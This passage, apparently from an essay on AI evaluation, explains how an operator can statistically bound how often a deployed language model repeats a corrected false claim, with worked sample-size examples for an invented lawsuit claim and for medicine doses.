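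The main standard for a deployed product should be whether users still see the false claim, not how deeply the model holds the corrected belief. A correction made through a system prompt notice or a retrieved record could fail a probe for the old belief even if no user ever saw the claim again. A model can also hold the right belief and still repeat the lawsuit claim from a blog post in its context. Depth tests are still a valuable additional requirement when the correction is in the weights, because they show whether it is likely to survive pressure that the sample of questions didn't include.

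The solar company wants the model never to repeat the claim, and a German injunction requires the same, but sampling can't establish that. To show that the rate is no higher than the one in 97,000 from the legal example, the operator would need nearly 300,000 independent answers without the falsehood. At 5,000 real questions a year, that would take about 60 years.

A bounded recurrence rate is therefore the best basic standard, and the bound should depend on the harm. If users ask *N* relevant questions in a year and the operator is prepared to accept at most *T* repetitions, then *R* must be below *T*/*N*. The number of clean, independent answers it needs is

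$$n\approx\frac{3N}{sT}$$

A wrong founding year is a nuisance, so the operator might accept 50 repetitions in 5,000 answers. That requires a bound of 1% and, with a grader that catches 80% of repetitions, 375 clean answers. The company can lose customers over the invented lawsuit, so five repetitions a year might be the most the operator could justify. That requires 3,750 clean answers, most of which would have to come from live traffic. Until the operator has that many, it can report that the claim didn't appear in 400 varied questions and give the bound of 0.9%, but it shouldn't yet call the lawsuit claim corrected.

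For a dangerous error, the test would have to be impossibly large. If a chatbot receives a million questions a month about a medicine and even one wrong dose a month is too many, the operator would need 3.75 million test answers without a wrong dose. The test would also have to include tasks where the model could use a wrong dose without stating it, such as calculating how many tablets to pack for a trip. The operator should instead adopt a rule like Anthropic's for children's medicines, which keeps the model from giving doses from memory. The operator can then test whether the model follows that rule, and have software check every dose in an answer against the label before the user sees it.
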